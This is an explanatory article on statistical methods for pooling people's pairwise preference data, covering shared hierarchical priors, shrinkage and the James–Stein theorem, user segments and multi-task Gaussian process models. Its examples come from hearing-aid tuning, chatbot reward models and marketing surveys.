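# Pooling preference data across people: shared priors, multi-task models and user segments

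## Why pool people's preferences, and what are the alternatives?

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two options they prefer, such as two hearing aid settings, two package holidays or two chatbot replies. A program uses these answers to predict choices the person has not yet made.

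Most people give too few answers to estimate their preferences precisely, but a large group gives many in total. Pooling means using some people's answers to help estimate the preferences of others. It can be complete, with one set of preferences standing for everybody, or partial.

### From comparisons to a utility function

Most methods assume that a person's choices reflect a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes more. Nobody observes these numbers directly. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives two conditions for such a function to exist when the set of options is finite. The person must never prefer both x to y and y to x, and if they prefer neither x to z nor z to y, they must not prefer x to y. People break these rules and sometimes answer the same question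 differently an hour later, so a statistical model has to allow for error.

The Bradley–Terry model does this by making the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

If u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Equal utilities give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate utilities from choices. If someone picks A in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 1. With many options, a program searches for the utilities that make the whole set of recorded answers most probable. Only differences between utilities matter, because adding ten to every utility changes no prediction.

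Predicting choices between options that nobody has compared requires a description of the options. In the simplest models, utility is a weighted sum of features such as price and battery life, and the weights are the person's preferences. For chatbots, a neural network takes a question and a reply as input and outputs the utility. Researchers in that field call the utility function a reward function and the trained network a reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in its account of the standard method.

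### Why each person gives so few answers

Hearing aids can suppress background noise, but strong suppression also distorts speech, and listeners differ in which they mind more. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023) had each listener compare ten strengths of noise reduction. They played every pair twice in each order, so each person made 180 comparisons in about an hour and a half. They consider that too many for a clinic, where 10 to 20 comparisons, taking about five to ten minutes, would be more realistic.

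That is what it takes to tune a single parameter. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes one project that searched a 24-dimensional space. In ordinary practice, fitters start from a prescription based largely on population data and often leave noise reduction at the manufacturer's default. Houben and colleagues cite a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% used that default.

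Rating chatbot replies takes less equipment, but the typical rater does very little of it. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the site, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyse a later log with 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so they only approximate people. The typical visitor votes even less than the average, because a small group votes far more. In the part of the log that Chen and colleagues study most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. A log of that size has plenty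 of data for ranking models but very little about what any one voter likes.

Human attention limits how much preference data can be collected. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can generate unlimited replies, but a person has to read two of them and choose between them for every label.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics can start from an informed guess about a person. It represents what is unknown about them as a probability distribution, called the prior before they have answered any questions and the posterior afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a candidate utility function is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that someone with that function would have given the recorded answers.

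Suppose an audiologist knows from earlier patients that 80% like strong noise reduction and 20% like weak, and that people in either group pick the kind they like 73% of the time. A new patient then has a 20% probability of liking weak noise reduction. One answer in favour of weak raises this to 0.2 × 0.73 / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 40%. Three such answers in a row raise it to 83%.

An audiologist who ignored the earlier patients and started from 50% would have reached 73% after one answer. That would be overconfident, because most patients who give one such answer belong to the majority and happened to choose against their usual taste. Taking the earlier patients into account makes the audiologist more cautious, but it also means that patients who really do like weak noise reduction take longer to convince the audiologist.

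### Four ways of handling many people

Complete pooling fits one set of preferences to everyone's answers, as though one person gave them all. Most reward models for chatbots work this way. This approach has the fewest quantities to estimate, so *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026), a tutorial on statistical modelling, calls it a natural first option.

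Pooling works poorly when people disagree. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. The shared reward function scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the majority's reply leaves the other 49% dissatisfied every time. If it instead gives each reply as often as people prefer it, everyone is dissatisfied about half the time.

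No pooling, the opposite extreme, fits each person's preferences from that person's answers alone. This preserves real differences between people, but it also preserves patterns that arose by chance. *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, illustrates this with race times. One runner in their fifties happened to get faster over five races, so a model fitted to those five results predicts that the runner will keep getting faster into their sixties. The other 35 runners, who mostly slowed down with age, have no influence on the prediction. The approach also can't make a prediction for someone who has never raced. Preference learning has the same problem, called cold start, when a new person has not yet given any answers.

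Partial pooling keeps a separate utility function for each person but gives all of them the same prior, which the program learns from everyone's answers. This hierarchical prior describes how preferences vary across the population. Its mean represents the typical person, and its spread measures how much people differ. Individual estimates move towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage, and they move furthest for people who have given few answers. The next section derives the formula. A case study from the developers of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, points out that the two extremes are limits of this model. With a spread of zero everybody is identical, which is complete pooling, and with an infinite spread nobody's answers carry any information about anyone else, which is no pooling. In machine learning, a model that learns several related functions together, here one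 per person, is called a multi-task model.

The remaining approach divides people into segments and learns one set of preferences for each. Houben and colleagues, for example, sorted their 30 listeners into groups that liked no noise reduction, a medium amount or a lot, so that a clinic could offer three presets. Usually nobody knows in advance which segment each person belongs to, so a finite mixture model estimates the memberships and the segments' preferences together. The audiologist's calculation above used a two-segment model, with a prior that allowed only two kinds of patient.

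| Approach | What people share | Number of models | What happens to a person with unusual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | One utility function | One | Receives the population's preferences, however many answers they give |
| No pooling | Nothing | One per person | Keeps their own preferences, but the estimate is unreliable until they have given many answers |
| Partial pooling | A hierarchical prior | One per person, plus the prior | Starts out looking typical and moves towards their own preferences as answers accumulate |
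| Segments | One utility function within each segment | One per segment | Receives the preferences of the closest segment, which may be a poor fit |

These approaches differ in how they handle cold start, when a new person has not yet provided any preference data. Complete pooling treats the newcomer like everyone else. Partial pooling starts from the population's distribution, so its first guess is the typical person's preferences, with an estimate of how far off that guess could be. A segment model starts with the probability that the newcomer belongs to each segment, and a few well-chosen questions may be enough to place them in one.

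### Utility functions without a fixed shape

A weighted sum of features cannot represent every taste. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of Alice, who likes one temperature at home for exercise, another for work and a third for relaxing. A graph of her utility against temperature has three peaks, but a weighted sum with temperature as its only feature always gives a straight line.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that does not fix their shape beforehand. Under it, similar inputs tend to have similar values. More exactly, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several quantities at once). A formula called the kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and so determines how closely the values at 19 and 20 degrees should agree compared with those at 19 and 25.

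A prior over Alice's utility function can be drawn as hundreds of smooth curves on a graph with temperature along the bottom, each curve a utility function she might have. When Alice says she prefers 19 degrees to 15, every curve that is lower at 19 than at 15 fades. After she has answered 19 of the 120 possible pairs of whole degrees from 10 to 25, the curves that are still dark agree closely at temperatures she has compared often and spread out at those she has rarely compared. These dark curves are the posterior. This example covers one person, and a later section explains how to link the curves of several people.

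### Three reasons why answers differ

Two people who give different answers may still have the same preferences. One of them may have answered at random, or nearly at random, because the options were hard to tell apart. In Houben and colleagues' experiment, two participants left early, saying they heard no difference between the sounds. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this kind of noise by making the odds of choosing either option closer to 50/50 as their utilities get closer.

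People's preferences can also reverse when the situation changes. Tasnim and colleagues describe a study in which 20 people with hearing loss compared two settings. Across all the sounds, they liked the two equally, but they preferred one for soft speech and the other for cafeteria noise. A model without information about the surroundings would wrongly predict that they were indifferent. Adding the situation to the input fixes this, because the utility function then scores a setting in a cafeteria instead of a setting in general. Time can be part of the situation too. Chen and colleagues find that the same Chatbot Arena voters became more inclined over the months to call both replies bad, even though the models had not changed.

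Heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people's preferences, is the only reason to learn different utility functions for different people, but it is easy to confuse with noise. Suppose that everyone answers one question once and 60% choose A. It could be that 60% of people would always choose A and 40% would always choose B, or that everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it six times out of ten. The tally is the same either way, but complete pooling would misrepresent 40% of people in the first case and be harmless in the second.

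To tell whether people have different preferences or just answer inconsistently, we need several related answers from each person, so that we can compare the variation within one person's answers with the variation between people. Single answers from more people would not be enough. Houben and colleagues could make the comparison because their listeners judged every pair repeatedly. A log with fewer than four votes per voter, most of them on different prompts, provides much less evidence.

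### Where the methods came from

*What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea of combining local with general information to Laplace and Gauss, with practical use in animal breeding by the 1950s. Its application to preferences comes mostly from marketing, particularly conjoint analysis, which measures how people trade off product attributes by asking them to choose between invented products. Respondents tire after about a dozen choices, so researchers get little data from each person. In the 1990s, marketing researchers addressed this with finite mixture models, which divided the market into segments, and hierarchical models, which estimated preferences for each respondent. Allenby and Ginter published an early hierarchical model in 1995, and Lenk and colleagues followed in 1996.

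Chu and Ghahramani introduced Gaussian processes to preference learning in 2005. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, combined Gaussian processes with a hierarchical prior. They had 576 comparisons from each of 32 listeners, some with normal hearing and some with impaired hearing. They treated each listener in turn as a newcomer and learned the prior from the others in the same hearing group.

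Researchers working on reward models for chatbots took up the problem later, mostly from 2024 onwards. Xu and colleagues distinguish three families of models. Some take information about the user as an extra input, some add a small set of parameters for each user to a shared network, and some are trained as a common starting point that a few answers can adapt. Barreto and colleagues' model uses a shared reward basis, a small set of reward functions that are common to all users but weighted differently for each. Once the basis is in place, a new user's answers only have to determine the weights.

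## How does a shared prior decide how much to borrow from other people?

A shared prior pulls a person's estimate towards the population mean more strongly when people differ less from one another and when the person's own answers are less reliable. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single taste weight, such as how much someone cares about a phone's battery life.

### The formula for one weight

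Suppose the weight has mean m and variance T across the population. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so T is large when people differ a lot. One person has an unknown weight θ. Their n answers, taken alone, give an estimate y that is right on average but has random error with variance V = s/n, where s is the variance of an estimate from a single answer.

Partial pooling places the person's estimate between y and m:

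estimate = m + B(y − m), where B = T / (T + V)

B is the weight on the person's own data, and 1 − B is the weight on the population mean, m. When T equals V, the estimate is halfway between the two. When people hardly differ, T is close to zero and the estimate stays near m whatever the person answers. As the person answers more questions, V shrinks, B approaches 1 and other people's answers have less influence on the estimate.

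Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula if the taste weights and the errors both follow bell curves. Otherwise, the formula still has the lowest squared error, averaged over the population, of all rules that mix y and m in fixed proportions.

Replacing V with s/n gives B = n / (n + s/T), so the prior counts for as much as s/T answers from the person. With s = 4 and T = 0.25, that is 16 answers, so someone who has answered 16 questions gets an estimate halfway between their own data and the population mean.

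A value of about 4 for s suits pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, s is roughly 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first of two options that differ by one unit of the attribute. This is about 4 for a person who is close to indifferent and higher for anyone with a clear preference. The approximation needs a fair number of answers. If someone has chosen the longer battery life in all three comparisons, the weight that best fits their answers is infinite. Without pooling, that person has no usable estimate, but a prior keeps the estimate finite.

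### Who gains and who loses

Let d = θ − m be the person's distance from the population mean. Partial pooling shifts their estimate towards the mean by (1 − B)d on average, which adds (1 − B)²d² to their expected squared error. In return, the random error in their answers counts only in part and adds B²V. The total is

(1 − B)²d² + B²V

With no pooling, the expected squared error is V. Borrowing is therefore better when (1 − B)²d² is less than (1 − B²)V. Dividing both sides by (1 − B)² gives d² < V(1 + B)/(1 − B), and substituting T/(T + V) for B reduces this to

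d² < 2T + V

Since d² averages T over the population, a typical person meets this condition easily. The average error across everyone is BV, which is always below V. Borrowing can increase the error for people far from the mean, and this becomes more likely as they answer more questions, because V falls and the limit on d² tightens towards 2T. In a bell-curve population, about 16% of people lie beyond that final limit, but the increase in their error shrinks with more answers as B approaches 1.

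A population with a small minority shows how uneven the effect can be. Suppose 90% of people have a weight of +2/3 and 10% have a weight of −1, so the minority dislikes something that most people like. The mean is 0.9 × 2/3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The majority is 1/6 from the mean and the minority 1.5, so the variance is 0.9 × (1/6)² + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.25. With s = 4, the results are:

| Answers per person | Weight on own data | Minority member's expected estimate (truth: −1) | Error with no pooling, anyone | Error with partial pooling, average | Error with partial pooling, majority | Error with partial pooling, minority |
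|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.48 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

After four answers, partial pooling cuts the average squared error to a fifth of what it would be with no pooling, but raises the minority member's error by almost half. Their expected estimate is still positive, so the program would recommend what they dislike. It reaches zero at eight answers and has the right sign only after that.

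For this person d² is 2.25, and the limit is 0.5 + 4/n. Borrowing helps for their first two answers, when their own data are so noisy that even a misleading prior is an improvement. From the third answer on, borrowing makes the estimate worse than using their own data alone. Its error still falls as they answer more, but more slowly, and at 16 answers it is two and a half times the error from their own data alone.

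This happens partly because a mean and a variance describe this population poorly, since nobody in it has a weight near 0.5. A segment model with two groups could move the person's estimated weight to −1 sooner, as a later section explains. The calculation also counts every person's error equally, and whether that is acceptable when the minority's values are at stake is a separate question.

### Estimating the prior from the same answers

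In practice m and T are unknown, so the program has to estimate them from everyone's answers. The average of the individual estimates gives m. The variance of those estimates is T + V, because random error makes people look more different than they are, so subtracting V leaves an estimate of T. If everyone in the 90/10 population gives four answers, their separate estimates will have a variance of about 1.25. Random error accounts for 1, and the remaining 0.25 is heterogeneity.

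Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it uses Bayes' rule with a prior estimated from data. It needs enough people to estimate T reliably. With 20 people from this population, the estimate of T has a standard error of about 0.4, which is larger than T itself. The estimate will often be negative, and the program then sets T to zero and treats everyone as identical. With 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.06.

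Estimating the prior can still add only a little error. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, by Efron and Hastie, gives an example with 20 people in which T and V both equal 1. The expected total squared error is 20 with no pooling, 10 with partial pooling if m and T are known, and 11.5 with partial pooling if the program has to estimate them from those 20 people.

People rarely give equal numbers of answers, so each person needs their own shrinkage factor B. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows the effect with infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second-highest was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4. Shrinkage cut the first figure to 3.5% and the second to 19%,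 so the two cities swapped order. In the same way, a user with three emphatic answers can end up with an estimate closer to the average than a user with fifty mild ones.

### What the James–Stein theorem guarantees

The average improvement described so far seems to depend on people being drawn from one population. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that it doesn't. Their theorem concerns N unknown quantities, each with one estimate whose error follows a bell curve with variance 1. The James–Stein estimator shrinks all of them towards their average, with

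B = 1 − (N − 3)/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their average. If N is at least 4, the expected total squared error is lower than with no pooling, whatever the true values are. The quantities need not have anything to do with each other. The gain may be tiny, though: if the true values are far apart, S is large, B is close to 1 and the estimates barely move.

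The guarantee covers only the total error across people. Efron and Morris warn that an individual's expected error can be up to about N/4 times as large as with no pooling. They tested the estimator on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 batting attempts in 1970 to predict his success rate for the rest of the season. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale they chose to make the errors comparable, and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He succeeded in 40% of his early attempts and 34.6% of his later ones, but the shrunken estimate was 29%.

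One season's result could be due to chance, so Efron and Hastie simulated 1,000 early seasons of 90 attempts each for a similar table of 18 players, treating the players' later averages as the truth. Shrinkage reduced the typical error for 14 players and increased it for the two best hitters and the two worst. Clemente's typical error rose from 4.9 to 7.7 percentage points, and all 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were too low.

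One safeguard is to limit how far shrinkage can move any person's estimate. Efron and Morris calculate that, with 18 players, pooling can make an individual's error up to 4.6 times what it would be without pooling. Limiting the movement to about two-thirds of a standard error lowers that maximum to 1.5 times and keeps 80% of the total reduction in error. The limit would help the minority in the 90/10 example but make everyone else's estimates somewhat less accurate.

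Another remedy is to use what is already known about the person. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* points out that a baseball fan would have known that Clemente had led the league in earlier years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.

### Several weights and known facts

Real options differ in many attributes, so the prior has a mean for every weight and a covariance matrix, a table of how much each weight varies across people and which weights tend to rise and fall together. The formula has the same form, with matrices in place of numbers: B = T(T + V)⁻¹. Because the weights are linked, an answer about one attribute can change the estimate for another.

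Allenby and Rossi's *Hierarchical Bayes Model* gives an example from a telephone survey. A regional bank wanted to sell credit cards outside its home area, and 946 customers made 13 to 17 comparisons each, almost 15,000 in total. The two cards in each comparison differed in only two attributes, and no customer answered questions about every attribute. Someone who traded interest rates against annual fees, for instance, never compared rebates or credit lines, so without pooling the bank would know nothing about what that person thought of them.

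The hierarchical model can fill such gaps using the covariance between customers' weights. On average, customers gave a low annual fee (compared with a high one) a weight of 4.2 and an out-of-state bank a weight of −3.8. The two weights had variances of 13.5 and 15.9 and a covariance of 8.1, which is a correlation of 0.55, so customers who cared more about the fee tended to mind the out-of-state bank less.

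Suppose the bank learns that one customer's weight for the low fee is 4 above average. The best guess for their out-of-state weight then rises by 4 × 8.1/13.5 = 2.4, from −3.8 to −1.4, even if they have never answered a question about banks. The variance falls from 15.9 to 11.0, a useful but modest gain that leaves about 70% of the original variance. As with any other borrowing, the estimate gets worse for customers who don't fit the pattern, such as one who cares a lot about fees and also distrusts distant banks.

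Known facts about a person can shift the mean towards which the model shrinks their estimate. In the credit-card survey, women's weight for a low annual fee was 1.3 higher than men's on average, and each extra year of age lowered the weight for a low fixed interest rate by 0.025. The model learns these differences along with its other parameters. The estimate for a 70-year-old woman therefore starts from a different prior mean than the estimate for a 25-year-old man, but each still moves towards the person's own preferences as they answer.

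Facts such as age, income and gender may explain little about people's preferences. After the model accounts for all three, the preference for the low annual fee still has a variance of 13.5, or a standard deviation of 3.7, so two women usually differ from each other much more than women differ from men on average.

### Learning with few answers per person

The empirical Bayes method described above starts from a separate estimate for each person. When a questionnaire is short and covers many attributes, those estimates may not exist. Ordinary least squares, for example, needs at least as many answers from a person as there are weights to estimate.

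Hierarchical models avoid this by estimating the individuals and the population together. Allenby and Rossi use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that alternates between two steps. It first draws plausible weights for each customer, given that customer's answers and the current prior. It then draws a new prior, meaning new averages, covariances, and effects of characteristics such as age, given all the customers' current weights. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the draws stabilized after about 6,000. From then on, each customer's draws represent that customer's posterior. They also reflect uncertainty about the prior, which basic empirical Bayes leaves out.

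In their 1996 paper, *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, Lenk and colleagues tested whether this works when each person answers very few questions. They took people's ratings of a full set of invented products and deleted some at random. The hierarchical model could still estimate each person's weights, and how much the weights varied across people, when too few ratings remained for least squares to work.

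They also asked how to spend a fixed research budget. When people differ a lot compared with the noise in their answers, it is better to question more people and ask each one fewer questions. The one-weight formula shows why. If N people give n answers each, the estimate of the population mean has variance (T + s/n)/N. Extra answers from the same people reduce only s/n, while extra people reduce the whole expression. In the 90/10 population, 400 answers from 100 people give a variance of 0.0125, and 400 answers from 25 people give 0.02. This advice applies to learning the prior, and serving a particular person well still requires answers from that person.

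Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, measured how quickly individual estimates improve, using simulated customers whose true weights they knew. The weights had a standard deviation of 1 across the population. A customer's estimate was off by 0.8 on average before any choices, 0.72 after one choice, about 0.45 after 10, 0.35 after 20 and 0.25 after 50, so most of the improvement came in the first ten choices. If the prior counts for five choices, the formula for a single weight gives very similar figures of 0.73, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.24 after 1, 10, 20 and 50 choices.

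Revelt and Train then used a survey in which 361 households chose between electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times, and they predicted each household's last choice. With the population prior alone, the model gave the chosen offer an average probability of 0.35. Adding the household's own earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 households and got worse for the other 101. Revelt and Train suggest that some of the last questions involved new trade-offs, for which the earlier answers were a poor guide. One household they describe liked long contracts, which most people disliked. After at most 11 choices, its estimate had the opposite sign from the population mean, so a prior centred on the majority did not prevent the model from detecting an unusual taste.

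An individual estimate based on ten or so answers is still very uncertain. Allenby and Rossi warn that using only the average of a customer's posterior makes predictions overconfident, and they recommend using all the draws. Revelt and Train found that the average alone gave the chosen offers a slightly higher probability than using all the draws did. That doesn't establish that the average predicts better, because confident correct predictions raise the mean probability while confident mistakes barely lower it.

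### How much a prior is worth before the first answer

At cold start, B is zero and predictions depend entirely on the prior. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) measured how much a good prior helps at that point and how long the benefit lasts. They used seven existing data sets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, including the survey that Allenby and Rossi analysed. Six contain choices between invented options, and the seventh records real trips in London. From each data set, they set aside 100 random people as test users. They revealed each test user's choices one at a time and predicted three held-back choices.

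All the priors fed into the same weighted-sum model of utility. The uninformed prior centred every weight on zero, so it did not include even a preference for lower prices. The hierarchical prior came from everyone who was not a test user, between 284 and 1,204 people. A second version also used facts such as age, income and trip purpose.

The study's own method is meant for when there are no earlier users. A language model reads a description of the person and answers questions such as how many Swiss francs they would pay to save an hour of travel. A formula converts its answers into the prior's means. The table shows the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the test users answered anything. The last column, explained below, compares the language model's guess with a survey.

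| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model's guess | Hierarchical prior | Hierarchical prior with personal facts | Survey size that matches the guess (log-loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel (Swissmetro) | 25.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 10 people |
| London trips | 21.6 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 18 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 6 |
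| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 12 |

The hierarchical prior beat the uninformed one on every data set, by 11 to 50 percentage points. The largest gaps overstate the benefit somewhat, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London data (where guessing would score 35% and 25%). When weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, an option with extreme attributes looks best about half the time and an option in the middle seldom does, so the averaged predictions favour very slow or very expensive journeys, which travellers tend to avoid. On the Swiss data, the hierarchical prior's lead was 43 points over the uninformed prior and about 33 over guessing.

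Personal facts added 7 to 8 points for London trips and beer, and less than 2 points elsewhere. Whether a household owns a car, for example, clearly matters for how people travel around London. Age, gender and income were almost no help in predicting which credit card someone would choose, which is consistent with the large unexplained variances in Allenby and Rossi's analysis.

The gaps narrowed quickly once test users started to answer. On the London, beer and electric-car data, the uninformed prior matched the accuracy of the language model's guess after a single choice. On the Swiss data, the hierarchical prior's lead over the uninformed prior shrank from 43 points to somewhere between 7 and 9 after six choices. At that point the hierarchical prior predicted 77.0% correctly, compared with 72.4% for the language model's guess. The hierarchical prior stayed ahead on all seven data sets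 for as long as the researchers could follow every user.

To find out why the hierarchical prior stayed ahead, Arcanjo and colleagues combined the means of one prior with the covariance of the other. Before any answers, accuracy depended almost entirely on the means. Giving the language model's prior the hierarchical covariance changed its accuracy by at most 2 points. Later the covariance mattered more, because it determines how far each answer moves the estimates of all the weights. On the credit-card data after 11 choices, the language model's prior reached 70.9% with its own covariance, which treats the weights as unrelated, and 77.5% with the hierarchical one. The full hierarchical prior reached 77.9%. By that stage almost all of its advantage came from its covariance, which describes how preferences vary and go together, and hardly any from its means, which describe the average customer.

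A hierarchical prior must be fitted to enough people to be useful. The researchers fitted priors to random surveys of between 2 and 400 people and scored them by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the option the person chose. Unlike accuracy, log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and priors fitted to only a few people scored badly because they were far too confident. On the Chinese car data, the language model's guess had a log-loss of 1.150, worse than the uninformed prior's 1.100 but better than that of hierarchical priors fitted to fewer than about six people. A company with five survey respondents would have done better with the uninformed prior than with a hierarchical one. One likely reason is that the study used only the best estimates of the population's mean and covariance and left out the uncertainty about them, which is very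 large with five people.

The language model was also overconfident. The researchers had to widen the plausible range it gave for each quantity about 16-fold before the prior adapted to new answers as fast as one with a fixed, broad spread. They used the fixed spread for the main results.

The language model's guess was as useful as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people when measured by log-loss, depending on the data set. By accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except on the beer data, where the estimate was 65 people with a margin of error from 19 to 432. Most of the value came from general knowledge about the kind of choice. On five of the seven data sets, a guess for an unspecified "US car buyer" or "bank customer" was about as useful as one based on the person's own details.

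These figures come from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, and a frontier model might do better. Accuracy varied little among the eight small models the study compared, although one older model gave such implausible sums of money that its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on two data sets. Even a small survey gives a decent estimate of the average person. Once a survey included 25 people, its average matched or beat the language model's guess in log-loss on every data set.

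## How do Gaussian process models share whole preference functions between users?

The hierarchical models in the last section give each person a list of taste weights, which can't represent a utility function with several peaks, like Alice's for temperature. A Gaussian process can, and between 2009 and 2012 researchers developed three ways to link different people's functions. The first gives everyone the same prior over functions, the second assumes that people with similar characteristics have similar functions, and the third builds every person's function from the same few components in different proportions.

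All three start from a kernel over the options. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If ℓ is 3 degrees, then 19 and 20 degrees have a similarity of 0.95, while 19 and 25 have a similarity of 0.14. Evidence that Alice likes 19 degrees therefore raises the estimate for 20 almost as much as the estimate for 19, but hardly changes the estimate for 25. For options with several features, the formula adds up the squared differences across features.

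### One prior for everyone's function

Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2009), introduced the common prior. They wrote each person's utility function as a weighted sum of kernels:

U(x) = α₁κ(x, x₁) + α₂κ(x, x₂) + … + α_Nκ(x, x_N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the options that people compared. With a Gaussian kernel, each term is a bump centred on one of those options, and the person's coefficient α sets its height, which can be negative. The sum of the bumps can have several peaks. Since N coefficients describe the whole curve, the method from the last section applies. Everyone's coefficients come from one bell-curve prior with mean μ and covariance matrix C.

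The program learns μ and C by expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. In the E-step, the program works out each person's posterior from their answers and the current prior. It approximates this posterior with a bell curve and records the mean α̂ and the covariance matrix Ĉ.
2. In the M-step, the program updates the prior. The new μ is the average of everyone's α̂. The new C is the average of everyone's Ĉ plus the average of (α̂ − μ)(α̂ − μ)ᵀ, which measures how much the estimates differ between people.

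Each person's uncertainty is added because the estimates in the E-step have already moved towards the mean, so they vary less than people really do. The last section subtracted random error instead because it started from raw estimates, which vary more than people really do.

In the last section's population, where 90% of people like something and 10% dislike it, the shrunken estimates have a variance of 0.05 after each person gives four answers, and each person's remaining uncertainty is 0.2. These add up to the true variance of 0.25. If the program starts by guessing a variance of 1, its estimate falls to 0.81, 0.70 and 0.62 in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 0.25. In more complicated models, the program can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

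The hearing-aid study collected 576 comparisons from each of 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing. *Predicting preference judgments of individual normal and hearing-impaired listeners with Gaussian processes* (Groot, Heskes and colleagues, 2011) describes the sounds as sentences with three types of distortion at eight levels each, or 24 versions. With one coefficient per version, the prior has 24 means and 300 variances and covariances, and the program has to learn them from the 13 or 17 other listeners in the group. To keep the estimates stable, Birlutiu and colleagues added a fixed term to C that counts as much as one extra listener.

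The experiment compared two models of each left-out listener, one starting from the learned prior and the other from a flat prior with no information about preferences. Both models received the same answers and predicted the same held-back comparisons.

When the two models disagreed, the one with the learned prior was usually right, especially when the listener had given few answers. They disagreed less often as the listener gave more answers. In the charts, they disagreed on at most about 15% of predictions, and the model with the learned prior was right in at most about 80% of those cases. The learned prior therefore raised overall accuracy by at most about 9 percentage points (0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2)).

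Birlutiu and colleagues divided the listeners into the two hearing groups by hand and suggested that a later version could find groups automatically. Mixtures of Gaussian processes, covered in a later section, do this. Another limitation is that the weighted sum is equivalent to an ordinary Gaussian process only for the options in the data, so the two can give different predictions for a new sound.

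### A kernel over people and options

Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010), used descriptions of the people as well as the options. Their model has a single function f(t, x), the utility of option x to a person with characteristics t, such as age, gender and region. Its kernel multiplies two similarities:

covariance of f(t, x) and f(t′, x′) = κ_user(t, t′) × κ_item(x, x′)

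Suppose two people have a similarity of 0.8 and two kinds of sushi have a similarity of 0.5. The covariance between one person's utility for the first kind and the other person's utility for the second is then the product, 0.4. An answer from either person changes the predictions for both, more strongly when the people and the options are more alike. A new user who has answered nothing still gets a personal prediction, based on people with similar characteristics.

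The program first learns a length-scale for each characteristic by finding the values that make earlier users' answers most probable. A characteristic with a very long length-scale has almost no effect, so the program can ignore irrelevant ones. It then finds the most probable utilities for the earlier users and fits a Gaussian distribution around them. When a new person arrives, it adds their answers one at a time but keeps the length-scales fixed to save time.

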